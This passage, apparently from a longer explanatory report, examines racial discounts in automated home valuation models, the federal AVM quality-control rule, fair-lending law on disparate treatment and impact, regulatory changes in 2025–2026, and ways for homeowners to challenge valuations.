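| Drop location | $277,500 | 7.5% too low | 9% too high |
| Equalize average values of all houses | $330,000 | 10% too high | 29% too high |
| Equalize average values of similar houses | $300,000 | Correct | 18% too high |
| Add back 15% | $300,000 | Correct | 18% too high |

Dropping location also lowers the estimate for the Ash Street house to $277,500, which is 7.5 percent too low whichever explanation is right. If buyers do discriminate, dropping location halves the error on Birch Street but introduces an equal error on Ash Street.

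If discrimination lowered the $255,000 sale price by only $20,000, correcting for a 15 percent discount gives an estimate of $300,000, which is $25,000 too high and a larger error than the original $20,000. The corrected estimate is closer than the sale price to the discrimination-free value only if that value is above $277,500, which means discrimination lowered the price by more than about 8 percent.

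The range of discounts in the price studies would put the value of this house between $255,000 and about $331,000. A developer could minimize the largest possible error within that range by choosing the midpoint, about $293,000, which could be up to $38,000 too high or too low. An estimate left at $255,000 could be up to $76,000 too low, but not too high.

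## What the law requires of valuation models

No federal regulation on AVMs requires a lender to estimate what a home would be worth without discrimination. A lender that raised its estimates in Black neighborhoods to approach that value might break the law. The main regulation requires lenders to make sure their AVMs comply with nondiscrimination laws. Whether a model complies when it accurately predicts prices lowered by discrimination depends on how courts read the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Since 2025, federal agencies have been removing disparate impact from their regulations, but they can't remove it from the statutes.

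### The six-agency rule

In 2010 Congress told regulators to write quality control standards for automated valuation models used in mortgage lending. According to the Federal Register, six agencies published a proposal in June 2023, received about 50 comments, and adopted the rule largely as proposed in August 2024. The agencies are three bank regulators, a credit union regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

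The rule covers mortgage lenders, and companies that turn mortgages into securities, when they use an AVM to value a borrower's main home. It applies when a lender decides on a new loan, changes the terms of an existing one, or cuts a home equity credit line. It also applies when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac uses its own AVM to decide whether to waive an appraisal. In that case that company, not the lender, is responsible for the quality of the model.

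The rule doesn't cover second homes, the monitoring of existing loans, or an appraiser's use of an AVM as an aid. It also doesn't cover Cook County's tax model, because the county isn't lending. It doesn't directly bind vendors such as Veros, so a lender has to get the information it needs from the vendor.

A covered company must have policies and controls designed to meet five standards:

1. Ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates.
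2. Guard against tampering with the data.
3. Try to avoid conflicts of interest.
4. Test and review the model on random samples.
5. Comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws.

Congress wrote the first four requirements and let the agencies add others. The agencies added the fifth and warned that AVMs could reflect bias by "replicating systemic inaccuracies and historical patterns of discrimination". Those two dangers correspond roughly to measurement bias and historical bias. The agencies also noted that a single biased model could do widespread harm because it values so many homes.

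A lender could largely meet the standards on confidence and testing by comparing a model's estimates with sale prices, as Veros did in Chicago. If the estimate is supposed to predict the market price, the lender can be fully confident in a value of $255,000 for the Birch Street house, even though the agencies suggested that biased data could also reduce confidence in a model's estimates. Only the nondiscrimination standard could clearly require the lender to do more than compare estimates with sale prices.

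The agencies prescribed no test for discrimination, set no limit on racial gaps, and chose no measure of value to compare estimates with. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal agencies propose automated valuation model quality control rule* (2023) quotes their explanation that lenders with different businesses and risks may need different controls.

### The dispute over the nondiscrimination standard

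Many commenters supported the fifth standard. Several argued that AVMs learn from data shaped by prejudice and will reproduce it unless someone tests for it. One wanted lenders to test for disparate impact and look for less discriminatory models, since removing race from the inputs isn't enough. Another expected the standard to encourage the use of AVMs, whose inputs don't include the owner's identity.

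Opponents replied that lenders already had to obey nondiscrimination laws. Two commenters said that documented cases of bias in AVMs were uncommon, and one of them feared that the rule would push lenders back toward appraisers, whose personal biases an AVM avoids. Small banks and credit unions objected that they couldn't see inside a vendor's model and made too few loans to test it themselves.

That objection has merit. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent, a lender would need about 175 sales in Black neighborhoods and 175 in white ones for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point gap in average error. The agencies answered that lenders were already responsible for the vendors they hire and an independent testing organization could help.

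Pooling sales would solve the problem of small samples, but not the problem of a discount that appears in both the estimates and the sale prices. One commenter observed that people in the field don't agree on how to evaluate automated valuation models for fair lending. A flexible rule leaves room for better tests as researchers develop them, but it also lets a lender rely on a test that can't detect the problem the agencies warned about.

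Opponents have also tried to overturn the rule. Representative Clyde introduced a House resolution to nullify the CFPB's part of it, and PRIA's bill tracker page, *H.J.Res. 51*, lists its status as introduced. In March 2026, President Trump ordered regulators to consider changes to appraisal rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions expanding alternative valuation models and requiring fewer appraisals for low-risk loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026) also quotes a reference to artificial intelligence.

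The order doesn't itself revise any regulation, as the law firm Cooley's *Executive Order Seeks to Expand Access to Mortgage Credit* points out. As of the summer of 2026, the agencies don't seem to have amended the AVM rule, though they may have since. If they do what the order suggests, lenders will use AVMs for more loans, and the nondiscrimination standard will matter more.

### Disparate treatment by a model

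The underlying laws determine what that standard requires. ECOA bars discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, and the Fair Housing Act bars it in home lending and appraisal. Under either law, a lender can't use a different standard to value collateral because of race. The official commentary on ECOA's regulation applies this to the racial makeup of the home's neighborhood as well as to the applicant's race.

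Suppose a developer gives a model the Black share of each census tract's population, and the model learns to subtract 15 percent from home values on Birch Street. Using that input would probably be disparate treatment, even if it made the model more accurate. It would be a poor defense to say that the model predicts market prices, because the developer would be using race to predict them.

Most AVMs use location rather than race. To prove disparate treatment, a homeowner would then have to show that the developer or lender deliberately used location as a stand-in for race. The market price helps the defense here, because location also predicts flood risk and commuting time, which gives a developer an ordinary reason to include it. Disparate treatment would be hard to prove if a model reproduced a racial discount without anyone intending it.

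### Disparate impact, step by step

A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. HUD wrote the test for housing into a regulation in 2013, drawing on earlier housing cases and employment law, as HUD (2026) recounts in a proposal to remove that regulation. The test has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
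3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the same need.

Suppose a lender rejects 12 of every 100 refinance applicants in Black neighborhoods and 6 of every 100 in white neighborhoods because its AVM values their homes too low for the loan. The applicants have shown a disparity without estimating the discount, and the disparity remains even if sales ratios are equal.

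The lender would argue that the housing market caused the gap. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 case about where Texas supported low-income housing, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. But it required the person suing to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and a statistical gap alone doesn't show that. The applicants could reply that the lender chose to make loans depend on the AVM's estimate. The lender's claim that the AVM predicts the market price is therefore an argument about causation at this step, and a court could accept or reject it.

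The argument is stronger at the second step, because a lender needs to know what it could recover after a default. But the argument justifies using a model only as far as the model predicts the resale price, so it wouldn't excuse avoidable errors or help a company that used the valuation for something unrelated to resale.

At the third step, applicants might propose a model that estimates what homes would be worth without discrimination. It would value the Birch Street house at $300,000 and allow a larger loan. But if the house would still sell for $255,000, the new model wouldn't serve the lender's need as well, and the applicants would probably lose unless they could show that the extra lending was safe.

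They would have a better chance with an alternative that still predicts the market price. If the lender's AVM had a median error of 6 percent in Black neighborhoods and 3 percent in white ones, and a competing AVM that costs the same had errors of 4 and 3 percent, the lender would struggle to explain why it needs the first model. Such alternatives can exist, as Smith and colleagues found that adding data on homes usually made tax assessments both more accurate and less regressive. A lender could also order an appraisal whenever the AVM's confidence score is low.

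The test therefore applies more easily to the larger errors that some audits found in Black neighborhoods than to a discount in the prices themselves. Plaintiffs can challenge the errors while accepting market price as the model's target, but to challenge the discount they would have to ask a court to replace that target.

The Fair Housing Act also has an exemption that resembles a market price defense. It lets people in the business of furnishing appraisals consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. A vendor could argue that the exemption protects a model based on floor area and location. A homeowner could answer that running a computer model isn't furnishing an appraisal, or that the lender isn't in that business. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court treated the exemption as evidence that Congress expected disparate-impact claims, because appraisers wouldn't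 need it if the Act banned only intentional discrimination.

### Whether a lender may correct for a racial discount

The most direct correction is to divide the AVM's estimates in Black neighborhoods by 0.85. This would raise the estimate for the Birch Street house from $255,000 to $300,000. A house on Cedar Street, in a white neighborhood beside a highway, also sells for $255,000, but its estimate would not change. If loans are limited to 80 percent of the estimated value, the Birch Street owner could borrow $240,000 and the Cedar Street owner $204,000.

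The Cedar Street owner could claim disparate treatment. The correction depends on the neighborhood's racial makeup rather than the owner's own race, since white owners on Birch Street would get the higher value too, but the ECOA commentary treats the two in the same way. The lender might argue that it was removing discrimination from the estimate. To be persuasive, it would need good evidence that buyers' prejudice lowers prices on Birch Street and that the highway fully explains the price on Cedar Street. Even with this evidence, the correction would be legally risky.

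A government would also face a constitutional test. In an August document about organizations it funds, HUD (2026) argues that the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause allows a government to use race only when it has a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored method. HUD accepts that remedying the effects of the government's own identified discrimination can qualify. If Cook County adjusted valuations by race, a national estimate of the discount would be weak support because it wouldn't show what the county had done or how much each neighborhood had lost. The clause doesn't directly bind private lenders, but they still have to comply with the two statutes.

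ECOA also permits special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to people who might otherwise be refused it or get worse terms. A bank could once have used such a program to offer a larger loan or a lower rate while leaving the valuation at $255,000. But *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, reports that since July 2026 for-profit lenders can't use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The requirements for nonprofit programs and programs authorized by law didn't change.

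Changes that don't use race are safer, such as adding data on a home's condition or penalizing a model for overvaluing cheap homes. The reason for a change could still matter. The new ECOA commentary treats neutral criteria as disparate treatment if someone uses them as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. This wording might cover a lender that dropped location to raise values in Black neighborhoods, but probably not one that added a flood map because it improved predictions.

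Testing for racial gaps carries less legal risk than correcting them, because a test doesn't change anyone's valuation. The third step of a disparate-impact claim gives a lender reason to choose the model with the smaller racial gap, but someone could then object that the lender chose it because of race. The lender's position is strongest if that model is also at least as accurate as the alternatives.

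### Changes in regulation since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to review their regulations and consider amending or repealing those that impose it. The PAVE Task Force ended the same year.

In February 2026 the FHFA repealed its separate fair lending regulations for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as it had proposed in July 2025, according to FHFA's *Repeal of Fair Lending Oversight and Equitable Housing Finance Regulation* (2026). In 2025 it also changed how it examined fair lending and withdrew related guidance. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still have to obey the fair lending laws. The repeal matters for AVMs because few regulators examine them closely. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the FHFA had conducted examinations focused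 on AVMs. The CFPB's examinations of lenders could involve technology but didn't focus on particular products, and three other agencies generally hadn't carried out reviews of that kind.

The CFPB made the largest change to credit regulation when it ended the disparate-impact claims that Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had recognized since 1977. It proposed the change in November 2025, received more than 60,000 comments, and adopted it nearly unchanged in April 2026. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has stated that ECOA doesn't provide for such claims.

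The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 to overturn the new regulation. It argues that the regulation conflicts with ECOA, and that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and didn't answer them adequately. It also disputes the acting director's authority. The NCLC noted that the suit didn't ask the court to suspend the regulation in the meantime.

HUD proposed in January 2026 to remove its Fair Housing Act regulation on disparate impact and leave the question to the courts. A second proposal, issued in August, would remove disparate impact from HUD's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. It does not finalize the January proposal. Title VI's rulemaking provision excludes contracts of insurance or guaranty, so federal mortgage insurance alone wouldn't bring a lender under these regulations. The Justice Department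 made a similar change to its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.

HUD reopened the comment period for 60 days, until about October 9, but only for the Title VI changes. So in August the January plan was still a proposal, and the 2013 test, which HUD had reinstated in 2023, was still in its regulations.

| Source of law | Disparate-impact claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Allowed, under *Inclusive Communities* | Statute and ruling still apply |
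| HUD's Fair Housing Act regulation | Sets out the three steps | Proposed for removal in January 2026 |
| ECOA | In dispute | Statute unchanged |
| Regulation B | Denied | In effect since July 21, 2026; suit filed in May |
| AVM rule, fifth standard | Depends on the laws above | Took effect October 1, 2025 |

None of these regulatory changes altered a statute or overturned the 2015 ruling. A homeowner can still bring a disparate-impact claim over a mortgage under the Fair Housing Act, even if HUD removes its regulation. HUD says the removal wouldn't affect anyone's rights or obligations. But it would eliminate the department's written account of who has to prove what, and courts could then develop different versions of the test.

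Whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims is less certain, because *Inclusive Communities* concerned only the Fair Housing Act. Someone bringing one would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. HUD cites that ruling as a reason its own regulation has little value, but the ruling also means courts don't have to accept the CFPB's new position.

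The AVM rule's fifth standard requires compliance with whichever nondiscrimination laws apply, so its effect can change even if its wording stays the same. A lender that follows Regulation B might now check only for intentional discrimination under ECOA, but it would still have to consider disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act.

States can go further than federal law. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and in May 2026 Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its housing law. State attorneys general can also help enforce the federal AVM rule. A lender that works in several states has to consider state law as well as the federal changes.

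### The case for and against the changes

Supporters of the changes argue, based on the wording of the statutes, that the agencies had created a form of liability that Congress never enacted. The CFPB concluded that bringing Regulation B into line with ECOA's text outweighed the interests of people who had relied on the old version. HUD makes a similar argument about Title VI, which the Supreme Court said in 2001 bans only intentional discrimination.

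Supporters also worry about incentives. HUD argues that an organization may not know about a racial gap until it pays for an investigation, and then feels pressure to use race to close it. As a result, HUD says, the law "seems to both forbid and require the same conduct". If a lender with an accurate AVM faced a lawsuit over price differences it hadn't caused, it might raise valuations in Black neighborhoods to protect itself. Some borrowers would then owe more than their homes could sell for.

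The NCLC replies that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that in 1971 the Supreme Court read similar language in employment law to cover disparate impact. Reports from both houses of Congress said the same approach should apply to credit. Regulators then followed it for almost 50 years under presidents of both parties, and Congress amended ECOA several times without rejecting it.

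Critics of the changes can also point out that a racial gap was never enough by itself to decide a case. Under the old Regulation B, a lender could keep a practice that met a legitimate need unless a less harmful practice would meet that need equally well. These critics consider disparate impact especially important for automated decisions because a model has no intentions, and a developer may leave no record of why it chose certain inputs over others. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, a lender could keep using an AVM with needlessly large errors in Black neighborhoods as long as nobody had chosen it because of those errors.

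The fear that the law will force corrections to valuations is strongest where a court would treat any racial gap as unlawful. A court is unlikely to do so when a model predicts resale prices well, because the lender has a business justification for using it. The critics have the better argument when a model makes avoidable errors, because a lender can often reduce those errors without using race in any estimate. Courts will have to settle the separate dispute over what Congress meant, whatever the effect on valuations.

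### Challenging a valuation

An owner who can't prove discrimination may still be able to get a mistake corrected. The *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, which became law on July 11, 2026, requires four federal housing agencies to make sure that lenders have a procedure for borrowers to request a reconsidered valuation or another appraisal. The requirement covers federally backed mortgages on a borrower's main home, including those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy.

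Most large lenders already had such procedures, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act Is Now Law*, but these were based mainly on agency guidance and lending requirements. Appraisers supported the final version. In the Appraisal Institute's *New Law Enacted, Federal Updates and Market Trends Affecting Appraisers* (2026), its head of government relations calls the original proposal unworkable and welcomes the decision to leave the details to rulemaking. The institute's *Appraisal Provisions Included in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) describes the aim as a clear way to point out errors and omissions without letting people shop around for a higher value.

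Suppose an AVM misses the Birch Street house's second bathroom, which adds $10,000 to the price, and values the house at $245,000. The owner can point out the error and ask for $255,000. The racial discount would be harder to challenge, because the other sales on her street would support the discounted value. If she offered the Ash Street sale as evidence, the lender could answer that buyers pay more there.

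An applicant also has to see an estimate before she can challenge it. Regulation B generally requires a lender to give applicants for a first mortgage a copy of any written valuation developed for the application, including one from an AVM. The lender doesn't have to explain how the model works. If Fannie Mae uses its own AVM to waive the appraisal, the lender doesn't have to obtain a copy of that estimate for her. The 2026 act doesn't specify whether its procedure covers values from AVMs, so the agencies may have to decide.

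### The proposed appraisal database

Congress ordered GAO to study whether a public database of appraisals is feasible and to report within 240 days, or by about March 8, 2027. An earlier version of the legislation would have created the database. The study must cover costs, privacy risks, and which agency should run the database. It must also consider whether the database should include estimates from AVMs and records going back to January 2017.

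Goldstein and Squires see the act as a chance to start collecting appraisal data again. The Appraisal Institute stresses that the study has to weigh privacy and cost against the benefits. Both concerns are reasonable. Even without a name, a detailed record of a home's value and condition could reveal who lives there.

Research on bias would benefit most if the government could match appraisals with the mortgage data that lenders already report, which include applicants' race. Researchers could then compare valuations of homes owned by Black and white people on the same street, including owners whose applications failed. If the matched data also included AVM estimates, researchers could check whether a model and an appraiser made the same errors.

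Congress asked GAO to consider giving the full data only to government agencies, approved researchers and others with a compelling use for it, and giving the public a less detailed version. Once the report is finished, House and Senate committees must hold hearings on whether to build the database.
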